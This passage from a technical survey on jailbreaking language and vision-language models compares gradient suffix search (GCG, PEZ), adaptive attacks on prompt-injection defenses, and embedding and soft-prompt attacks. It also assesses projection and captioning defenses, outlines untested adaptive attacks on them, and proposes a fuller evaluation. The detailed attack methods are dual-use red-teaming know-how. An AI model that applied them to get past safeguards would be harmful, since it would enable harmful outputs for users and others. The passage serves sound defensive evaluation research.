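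$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla L ,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the slope at the current embedding.

This estimate is often wrong because the gradient is only reliable for small changes, and a token swap is a large one. GCG therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps. At each step it runs the model on 512 swaps from the shortlist and keeps the best one. BPDA similarly uses an approximation to choose a direction and the true discrete step to evaluate the result.

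A full run of 500 steps tests 256,000 of the $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. A sample this small would be very unlikely to succeed unless many suffixes work and partly successful ones lead toward better ones.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three older methods. In the table, "exact strings" is the percentage of harmful sentences that the attack made the model reproduce word for word. "New requests" is the percentage of 100 unseen harmful requests on which a single suffix worked.

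| Search method | Vicuna-7B, exact strings | Vicuna-7B, new requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 98 | 3 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 98 | 57 | 84 |

All four methods attacked the same models and could choose from the same finite set of inputs, so the differences in their results come from the search alone. AutoPrompt tests as many real swaps per step as GCG, but it limits each step to one position chosen in advance. An evaluator who used only GBDA and PEZ would have concluded that both models were almost perfectly robust.

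PEZ is essentially the straight-through estimator applied to text. It keeps a continuous vector, computes the gradient at the nearest real token, and uses it to update the vector. Similar surrogates worked well against pixel rounding and image tokenizers, but PEZ failed almost completely, probably because word embeddings lie so far apart that the identity function approximates the rounding step poorly. A text vocabulary may therefore be harder to attack than a codebook designed to reproduce pictures, at least with this kind of gradient.

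Even GCG can miss attacks that exist. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tests a version of Llama 3 trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. Standard GCG found no universal suffix that worked, even with a larger computing budget. A variant that attacks successive versions of the model saved during the defense's training found suffixes that succeeded 75.3 percent of the time on the first attempt and almost always within five. Few real attackers would have those saved versions, but the defended model was vulnerable to these suffixes even though standard GCG had not found them.

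Safety training also makes a large difference to robustness. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), models trained on human preferences were extremely hard to jailbreak with optimized suffixes, while models only fine-tuned on examples were highly susceptible. Both kinds take the same discrete input, so discreteness can't explain the difference. Preference training doesn't guarantee robustness either, since Llama-2-7B-Chat had it and GCG still succeeded on 84 percent of new requests.

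### Search by rewriting the prompt

An attacker can also change whole sentences at a time, guided by their meaning. This needs no gradient, and people did it before GCG existed. When GCG's suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of Zou's colleagues spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this kind of search against twelve published defenses for language models. In one attack, a language model proposed prompts and learned from their scores by reinforcement learning. In another, a language model rewrote the most promising prompts from a growing collection. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants and used a gradient attack where it suited the defense.

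The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two defenses that rely on carefully arranged prompts had let through as little as 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95 percent of the time. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2 to 96 percent. The most resistant of four filters that screen for attacks still let through 71 percent.

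Ten of the twelve defenses target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and 100 percent against Circuit Breakers. In earlier tests by Rando and colleagues, text attacks on Chameleon succeeded only 10.0 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers. The models differ, but the earlier attacks were probably too weak to show what an adaptive attacker could do.

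These results show that a finite vocabulary does not stop a determined attacker. They don't measure how well the strongest current models resist attacks, since Nasr and colleagues tested particular defenses on models available in 2025.

They also found evidence that discreteness makes attacks harder to automate. They report that gradient attacks on text are still unreliable because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects, and that none of their automated attacks is as dependable as PGD is on images. On a selected subset of tests, their automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. With image classifiers, by contrast, a simple program finds adversarial images far better than any person.

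### What continuous vectors add

The effect of discreteness can be measured more directly by removing it from a text model. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) did this by optimizing continuous vectors and feeding them to the model after a harmful request, in place of a suffix of real tokens. The attack needed nine iterations on average to get an answer that began by agreeing, which they describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks. That is plausible, since a full GCG run tests about 28,000 times as many candidates, although GCG may succeed well before the run ends.

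Even a single optimized vector was enough to break at least 99.4 percent of requests, counting a request as broken if any attempt during the optimization succeeded. The attacker gained both a smoother search and far more capacity, so this result doesn't show that gradients alone make the difference. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 65,536 bits, more than 200 times as much as 20 text tokens.

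Zou and colleagues call optimizing embedding vectors "relatively trivial", but they point out that the results usually don't correspond to real tokens. Rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens would probably ruin the attack, much as the success rate of the embedding attack on Chameleon fell from 70 percent to zero with the real tokenizer.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, provide an even clearer case, though they use it to make models safer. They shift the embeddings of a prompt slightly so that the model's answer becomes less harmful. Let $X$ be the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the harmfulness score that OpenAI's moderation service gives the answer. The method adds small random perturbations $U_1, \dots, U_N$, scaled by $\mu$, and estimates the slope as

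$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu} \, U_i .$$

It then moves $X$ a short distance against $g$ and repeats this until the score falls below 0.1. For Llama 3.1, the number of flagged answers to 2,000 adversarial prompts fell from 218 to zero, usually after one step. The number also fell to zero for three other models, and from 278 to 59 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 with a billion parameters.

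In every case, the vocabulary entry nearest to each shifted embedding was still the original token. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that about 100,000 tokens are spread thinly over a space of more than a thousand dimensions, so each token's cell is very large compared with the steps. Nearest-token projection would therefore return exactly the original prompt and remove the effect. It would do the same to any attack that stays inside the cells, however long the attacker searched.

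Some of the improvement may come from repeated tries, because the method stops at the first answer that scores low enough. On Llama 3.1, one random perturbation per step worked about as well as 32, so the direction may not matter much.

It is also unclear whether an attacker can do much harm within a cell. Saglam and Kalogerias tried to produce jailbreaks by reversing their method and failed. They think safety training has surrounded ordinary prompts with a broad region in which the model refuses. But the original answers already scored close to zero, so their noisy gradient estimate had almost no signal. An attacker with true gradients might do better.

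*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got harmful answers by shifting embeddings. As the shift increased, the model went from refusing, to answering harmfully, to no longer addressing the question. The full attack, which concentrates on the words that carry the harmful meaning, succeeded 96.43 percent of the time on average across six open models. It requires tampering with the model's files. Some of the shifts may be large enough to leave the original token's cell, but rounding would turn any shifted input back into an ordinary sequence of tokens, which the attacker could have typed.

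### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker without the weights often has to optimize an attack on another model, and continuous images have been surprisingly bad at carrying over.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Every optimized image jailbroke the model it was made for, but almost none worked on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Optimizing an image against eight varied models at once didn't help. Images transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models had started from identical weights and shared much of their training data, an image optimized on one raised the other's score for answers that were both harmful and helpful from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with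 about 87.5 percent for the attacked model.

Text attacks have transferred better between models, though not consistently. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models, then tried several per request on commercial ones. At least one suffix worked for 86.6 percent of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent on GPT-4 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2. Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have made it an unusually good stand-in for GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues found that attacks transferred inconsistently among 13 open models.

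Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the contrast by where the attack enters the model. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second stores its internal representations in rotated form. A change to the input then does equal harm to both. A change $\delta$ to the internal representation, however, shifts the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$, where $w$ holds the output weights and $Q$ is the rotation. If the attacker chose the best $\delta$ for the first network and $Q$ is random, the ratio of the two shifts averages zero and has a typical size of

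$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

in $H$ dimensions. For $H = 4{,}096$, that is about 1.2 percent, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

On this view, an image in an adapter model acts like a change to the internal representation, because each projector maps images differently, while text enters through words that all the models share. Gupta and colleagues optimized text suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tested them without any image on 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100 percent. Continuous vectors optimized on one language model mostly failed on others but worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model.

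If this is right, a shared vocabulary helps attackers in one way, by letting them reuse an attack on models they have never seen. Chameleon fits this explanation less well, because it converts images to discrete tokens, yet attack images still failed to transfer to its larger version.

Image attacks have since improved. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimized one image on Qwen2-VL while randomly moving, turning and resizing it, and penalized abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. They also rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of demanding exact words. The attack pairs the image with a text instruction to begin the answer in a certain way. On four other open models, the average success rate was 40.79 percent with the instruction alone, and adding the image raised it to 71.83 percent.

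On three small commercial models, the average was 32.26 percent, compared with 20.00 percent without an attack, so the image may have contributed little. More recently, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) describes using an open model to make images that get past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Cui and colleagues' image developed letter-like patterns, which they suspect transfer between models because many models learn to read text in pictures. A quantizer that keeps text readable would probably preserve these patterns, as it would typographic attacks, so the images that threaten closed models may be among the hardest for quantization to stop.

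### Who pays for discreteness

The evidence from text partly supports the search explanation. Harmful inputs exist in a fully discrete space, and finding them automatically takes more computation. Estimates of the increase range from about three times for text compared with images on Chameleon to the four orders of magnitude that Schwinn and colleagues report for tokens compared with free vectors.

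A GCG attack takes a modest amount of computation in absolute terms. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) puts a 500-step run at about 12 hours on two A100 processors, and the attacker can reuse a universal suffix on any number of requests. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made GCG's suffixes up to five times as universal without extra computation. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

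The extra work of attacking discrete input also falls mostly on attackers who have an easier option. Someone running an open model on their own computer can retrain it, and Schwinn and colleagues needed only 50 iterations of fine-tuning to make Llama 2 comply with 88.8 percent of harmful requests. Someone attacking a closed model already lacks access to its gradients, and can write persuasive text by hand.

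As with Chameleon's jailbreak images, that leaves mainly attackers who target someone else's copy of an open model. Discrete input can make their attack take hours of computation instead of a few gradient steps. Text has the further advantage that a person can see a gibberish suffix in a prompt, whereas an image that rounds to harmful tokens may still look like an ordinary photograph.

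## What an adaptive attacker could do against projection into text space

Nearest-token projection guarantees that no attacker can make an image do more than some sequence of vocabulary entries could do in the same positions. An ordinary adapter model doesn't have this limit. But optimized text jailbreaks many models, so the guarantee is only as good as the model's defenses against text. The guarantee fails if visual information can bypass the projection, as it would in Qwen3-VL, which injects visual tokens into several layers.

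Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on this projection. Ding and colleagues tested it only on harmful questions paired with ordinary, unoptimized pictures, so predictions about an attacker who knows the defense have to be based on related methods.

### Words, mixtures of words and captions

Let $E_1, \dots, E_V$ be the embeddings of the $V$ vocabulary entries, and let $v$ be a visual token. Hard projection, the form that Ding and colleagues used, picks the embedding whose direction is closest to that of $v$:

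$$\Pi(v) = E_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_k \frac{v \cdot E_k}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert E_k \rVert}.$$

The projection produces a list of tokens that a person could read. Because the measure used to choose each token ignores the length of $v$, an attacker can change the token only by turning $v$ toward a different one.

A softer version mixes tokens instead of choosing one. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, built a connector that gives every vocabulary entry a weight $p_k$ for each image patch and passes on the weighted average

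$$a = \sum_k p_k E_k, \qquad p_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k p_k = 1.$$

Two trained layers and a softmax compute the weights from the encoder's output. The resulting weighted average of the text embeddings always lies in their convex hull, the set of all such averages, but it is still as continuous as any other visual token. For example, the point halfway between the embeddings for "cat" and "piano" is in the hull but is not the embedding of either word.

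Captioning replaces the image with sentences. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECSO, the captioning defense that Ding and colleagues compared with their own. When the model flags its first answer as harmful, it captions the image with the user's question in view, then answers again from the caption alone, under an instruction to be "harmless and ethical".

### The weighted average against noise and against an attacker

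Masry and colleagues tested their connector's robustness by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the vision encoder's output. The average score on nine document-reading benchmarks fell from 58.81 to 57.14. With an ordinary projector trained on the same data, the average fell from 53.06 to 27.52.

This is a large difference, but the experiment involved no attacker. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, random noise moves a vector only about 1/32 as far in any chosen direction as a deliberate change of the same length in that direction. A connector can therefore average out noise and still respond strongly to a change that an attacker has chosen.

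An attacker could aim one easily, because every step of the connector has a usable slope. If $s_k$ is the score from which the softmax computes the weight $p_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s_k} = p_k \, (E_k - a).$$

In AlignVLM, raising a token's score moves the output toward that token's embedding, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate. The one-hot surrogate that Rando and colleagues used for Chameleon's tokenizer also averaged token embeddings, and 71.3 percent of their attacks succeeded with it in place. An ordinary gradient attack would probably work on AlignVLM too, although nobody appears to have tried one.

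If the distribution explanation is right, the connector could still help with ordinary harmful pictures, because it keeps visual tokens near text. Testing this would require measuring refusals, but Masry and colleagues measured how well their models read documents.

### What captioning achieved

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on eight scenarios from MM-SafetyBench, in which most of the harmful content is in the picture. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that were harmless. When the same requests came as text alone, 81.9 percent of its answers were harmless.

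| Picture | No defense | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scene | 85.0 | 95.4 |
| Harmful words written as an image | 48.1 | 90.3 |
| Generated scene with the words below it | 48.8 | 86.4 |

(The paper prints 31.7 and 32.1 as the undefended averages in the last two rows, but its own figures for the eight scenarios average 48.1 and 48.8.)

ECSO did better than plain text, so converting the image to words cannot account for all of the improvement. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction to be harmless and ethical. Another of their experiments suggests that, in some cases, most of the improvement came from this instruction and the second attempt. On VLSafe, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from about 20 to 91.8 percent. When they kept the image alongside the caption for the final answer, the share was still 85.6 percent.

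They also ran a control that the mapping experiment lacks. VLSafe pairs harmful questions with innocent pictures, and the questions make sense without the pictures. Four of the five models they tested gave harmless answers only about 20 percent of the time with the pictures, but all five did so nearly every time without them.

The pictures in VLSafe are harmless, so Ding and colleagues' explanation, that hard projection exposes harmful words, cannot account for the lower unsafe rate in the mapping experiment. The projection also left LLaVA-1.5-7B with 40 percent unsafe answers, where deleting the picture would apparently have left almost none. The two groups used different samples and judges, but the gap is large. Projected tokens seem to still interfere with refusals, though less than the original visual tokens do.

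### Attacking the captioner

Gou and colleagues did not test ECSO against an attacker who knew about it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, although that was not their main interest. They studied text jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request as a programming exercise or a problem in formal logic. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with ECSO, the programming version succeeded 83 percent of the time. Attaching an unrelated picture cut that to 10 percent, and a blank white picture lowered it almost as much.

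The picture held no harmful content to translate into words. Zhang, Guan and colleagues suspect that ECSO runs its extra safety check on any input with an image but not on text alone. If so, this success is also weak evidence that converting images to text restores refusals.

The adaptive test used GPT-4o-mini and 50 requests. The programming attack succeeded 78 percent of the time without a defense and 6 percent of the time with ECSO and a harmless picture. Replacing that picture with one whose caption would carry an instruction to comply raised the rate to 24 percent. Adding a preamble instead, which asked the model to begin innocently and leave out warnings, raised it only to 8 percent. Combining the new picture and the preamble lowered it to 2 percent, because the pushy wording provoked refusals.

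The defense therefore kept most of its effect, and many of the 12 successes that made up the 24 percent were only outlines of code. But the attack was mild, because the researchers did not optimize the picture against the captioner or try hiding the disguised request in the picture. Ding and colleagues had already combined an older adversarial image with a text instruction, neither designed to attack ECSO, and found that 95 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers were unsafe despite ECSO.

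An attacker with the model's weights has at least two better options, both untested. ECSO lets the model see the image while the model judges its own answer, so the attacker could optimize the image to make the model judge a harmful answer harmless. ECSO would then return the original answer without captioning the image. A defender can prevent this by hiding the image during the check, since Gou and colleagues found that the models judged their answers about as accurately without it.

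The attacker could also control the caption. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) shows that changing a small part of an image can make captioning models write a caption the attacker chooses. The final answer depends on the image only through that caption, which could contain a text jailbreak. To succeed, one image would have to produce a harmful first answer, a failed check, or a caption that works despite the instruction to be harmless. This is harder than an ordinary image jailbreak, but every step up to the caption has gradients.

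### A gradient for hard projection

Hard projection has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but people who optimize text prompts have already dealt with a very similar problem. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced PEZ, the straight-through method for text that did so badly against Vicuna and Llama 2. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes it as a version of projected gradient descent. It keeps a continuous prompt $P$ and repeats two steps:

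$$P' = \Pi(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma \, \nabla_{P'} L(P').$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\gamma$ is the step size.

Wen and colleagues explain why simpler methods do worse. Optimizing continuous vectors and projecting them only at the end usually produces a poor prompt, because the nearest tokens may not have the same effect. Projecting after every step and discarding the continuous prompt can stall the search, because each step may be too short to reach the next token.

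An image attack could use the same idea with pixels in place of the continuous prompt. Let $v(x)$ be the visual tokens for image $x$, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of slopes of those tokens with respect to the pixels. The attacker projects $v(x)$, computes the loss on the resulting words, and updates

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, J(x)^\top \nabla_{P'} L(P'), \qquad P' = \Pi(v(x)),$$

clipping the pixels to the allowed range after each step. The attacker can compute everything in this formula from the model's weights, so projection hides the gradient only from someone who doesn't look for a replacement.

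It is much less certain how useful that replacement would be. On a sentiment classification task, the real tokens PEZ found raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy from 80.8 to 88.1 percent. That is a little over half of the improvement from an unrestricted continuous prompt, which reached 93.4 percent. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses PEZ as a baseline. Jailbreaks seem to be harder, though, since PEZ mostly failed on the same chat models where GCG succeeded.

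An attacker could therefore search in two stages, as Kang and colleagues did with speech. GCG or a similar method would find the words, and the attacker would then fit the pixels to them. If $t_i$ is the token wanted at position $i$, and $S$ is the set of positions that matter, a suitable loss is

$$\sum_{i \in S} \max\Bigl(0,\; \kappa + \max_{k \neq t_i} \cos(v_i, E_k) - \cos(v_i, E_{t_i})\Bigr).$$

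It reaches zero when every chosen visual token is closer to its target than to any other vocabulary entry by at least $\kappa$. As with speech, this stage needs no surrogate for the rounding step.

### Which words can an image reach?

PEZ can move each vector anywhere, but an attacker who controls only the image is limited to visual tokens that the encoder can produce from some image. Changing the image also changes many visual tokens at once, so an attacker who wants 20 particular tokens in a row may find that fixing the last one disturbs the first.

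*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) cites a result that is encouraging for the attacker. Wybitul and colleagues optimized images to match text representations and obtained recognizable content even when they used the language model's first layer. But matching a text's general meaning is easier than landing in a particular token's cell at each of several positions.

They also compared visual tokens with a large collection of representations of words in sentences. In three models, a few of these representations were the nearest neighbors of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. If a model's plain vocabulary has similar hubs, hard projection would turn most patches into the same few tokens. This would help the defender by leaving the attacker fewer sequences to choose from, but the tokens would also carry little information about the picture.

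Even a short list of reachable words might be enough for an attacker, since choosing between two words at each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 positions gives more bits than 20 freely chosen text tokens. An evaluator could estimate the list's length with little compute by projecting many images, including optimized ones, and counting the distinct tokens at each position.

The language model may also refuse once it receives readable harmful words, as Ding and colleagues intend, but an attacker can search for sequences that avoid those words. When the image generator Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" because of a copyright dispute over a famous photograph, Wen and colleagues optimized a prompt that reproduced the photograph without the banned word.

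The attacker may have to change only a few tokens to defeat hard projection. Wang and colleagues believe that the visual information relevant to safety is in a small subset of the visual tokens. If a picture of knives triggers a refusal because some patches project to "weapons", pushing those patches to a neighboring word could be enough to avoid the refusal. That would be much easier than making the patches spell out a jailbreak.

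### Harm that survives as text

Projection cannot protect a model from harmful content that the model mishandles as text. In Gou and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless answers to only 47.7 percent of the text requests about malware, compared with 84.1 percent when generated scenes replaced the explicit words. Turning those scenes into clear words might well have made the model less safe, because it would have understood the request better. Gou and colleagues also left out five of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios because even text-only models did badly on them.

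Projection would stop typographic attacks only if it also garbled harmless writing, such as menus and invoices. Otherwise everything depends on the model's refusals.

An attacker could also use strings that look meaningless, like GCG's suffixes, which work without stating anything harmful. Some text defenses check for such gibberish, but hard projection turns harmless pictures into gibberish too. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) decoded visual tokens through the language model's vocabulary and got incoherent text in which only some of the words related to the picture. A filter strict enough to reject an adversarial string might therefore reject most photographs. A filter for specific harmful words would still work on the projected tokens, which is an advantage over AlignVLM's mixtures, but the Midjourney example shows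 how an attacker can avoid a word list.

Projection might even remove protection from newer models. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that attaching an unrelated picture to harmless requests made all five commercial models they tested refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate rose from 11 to 78 percent. They also note that recent closed models are no more likely to comply with a disguised request in an image than with one in text. These models seem to have learned to be more cautious with images. If that caution depends on recognizing visual tokens, replacing them with text tokens could remove it. The models would then be less safe, though they would also refuse fewer harmless requests.

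### How much of the picture would survive

Krojer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what nearest words capture. They took visual tokens from 15 vision-language models, listed the five closest vocabulary entries for each, and asked GPT-5 whether any of the five fitted that part of the image or its surroundings. On average across models and layers, 32 percent of the tokens had at least one fitting word. When they compared the tokens with words in sentences instead, the share rose to 68 percent.

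The 32 percent probably overstates what hard projection would preserve, since the projection keeps only the closest of the five. The figure also varies a lot between models. In the paper's own models built on Qwen2, fewer than 20 percent of visual tokens passed at any layer, while in those built on OLMo, between 34 and 62 percent passed from the input onward.

The reason seems to be that visual tokens resemble words the language model has already partly processed. Even at the input, they were most similar to text representations from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, where a word's representation already reflects the sentence around it. A visual token might correspond to "stories" in the sense of floors of a building, but the vocabulary has only one entry for all senses of the word.

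Nearest words are also unstable. Fan and colleagues found that the decoded words changed markedly when an object moved, changed size or appeared against a different background. A projected model's answers would therefore change for no good reason in ordinary use, and an attacker could change the tokens in many harmless-looking ways without adding noise.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, measured the loss of detail with codebooks designed for images. They trained the same language model on different versions of one encoder's output. Its average score on eight tests was 64.6 with continuous vectors and 51.2 with a single code per patch from a codebook of 16,384 entries. The largest drop was in reading, where its score on OCRBench fell from 676 to 367.

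A code from that codebook holds 14 bits, and one text token holds about 15 to 17 bits, depending on the vocabulary. Hard projection would therefore let each patch carry about as much information as in the version that scored 51.2. The real loss would probably be larger, because Zou, Li and colleagues fitted their codebook to images and trained the language model to use it, whereas the text vocabulary wasn't designed to describe patches.

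Training can help a vocabulary fit images better. In *Vision as a Dialect* (2025), each entry of the image codebook is a transformed copy of a word's embedding. Training adjusts the transformation but not the word embeddings. Zou, Li and colleagues report that the resulting model, Tar-7B, scores 39.0 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, compared with 64.3 for their own discrete model and 69.6 for the continuous Qwen3-VL-8B. The three models differ in much besides their visual tokens, so the codebook may explain only part of the gap.

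Discrete input doesn't have to lose this much. When Zou, Li and colleagues used 16 codes per patch instead of one, the average rose to 65.3, slightly above that of the continuous version. But this takes 224 bits per patch, and if the capacity explanation is right, each added bit that helps the model read also gives an attacker more capacity to exploit. AlignVLM avoids the loss by mixing word embeddings instead, and it did better at reading documents than an ordinary projector.

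Masry and colleagues argue that a patch contains too much information for one or a few tokens to represent. To support this, they averaged the connector's weights over all patches of 100 document images, and found that no token had an average weight above 0.0118. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average would also have been spread out if every patch had mapped to exactly one token but different patches had used different tokens. The codebook experiments support their conclusion better.

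### A test that could refute either side

A fair test should start with a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in text, since projection cannot restore refusals the model never had. The evaluator would compare the model's usual continuous tokens with hard projection, with and without retraining the model on projected tokens. Retraining matters because projection could otherwise ruin ordinary vision, and the defense would then fail for reasons unrelated to attacks.

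An evaluator would first add the controls missing from the mapping experiment: random vocabulary entries in place of the projected tokens, no image at all, and harmless questions about pictures. Some of the harmful requests should make sense without the picture, and others should depend on it. The evaluator would count refusals, irrelevant answers and harmful answers separately.

The attacks should then include

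- the surrogate gradient described above, with several step sizes and many random starting images;
- the two-stage search, which chooses the words first and the pixels second;
- a gradient-free search that changes pixels at random and keeps whatever helps;
- images optimized on the undefended model and on a smooth substitute for the projected one.

As in a re-test of Q-MLLM, testers should first check that each attack can make the model call a dog a cat, and they should count a request as defended only if every attack fails on it. With 500 requests, a difference between success rates of 10 and 15 percent would be a little over twice its standard error. The 50 requests in the ECSO test are too few to detect that difference reliably.

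These are the outcomes that would count against each side:

| Result | Claim it would undermine |
|---|---|
| Random tokens reduce harmful answers as much as the nearest tokens do | Projection works by giving the model words it can recognize as harmful |
| Adaptive attacks succeed about as often with projection as without it | Projection protects against an attacker who knows about it |
| Attacks easily change harmless answers but rarely add harmful ones beyond what the text alone produces | Projection only hides the gradient |
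| Adversarial training leaves fewer successful attacks at the same clean accuracy | Projection is the better use of the accuracy it costs |

The last comparison needs an adversarially trained encoder with continuous tokens, with a training radius chosen so that both models do equally well on unattacked images. The drops in score measured so far suggest that this is possible. Adversarial training at the largest radius lowered UniTok-MLLM's score by 12.3 points on its question sets, and using one code per patch lowered the score of Zou, Li and colleagues' model by 13.4 points on theirs. The evaluator should repeat the comparison with pixel changes limited to 8/255 and with no limit, because adversarial training prepares a model for small changes and a jailbreaker can make large ones.
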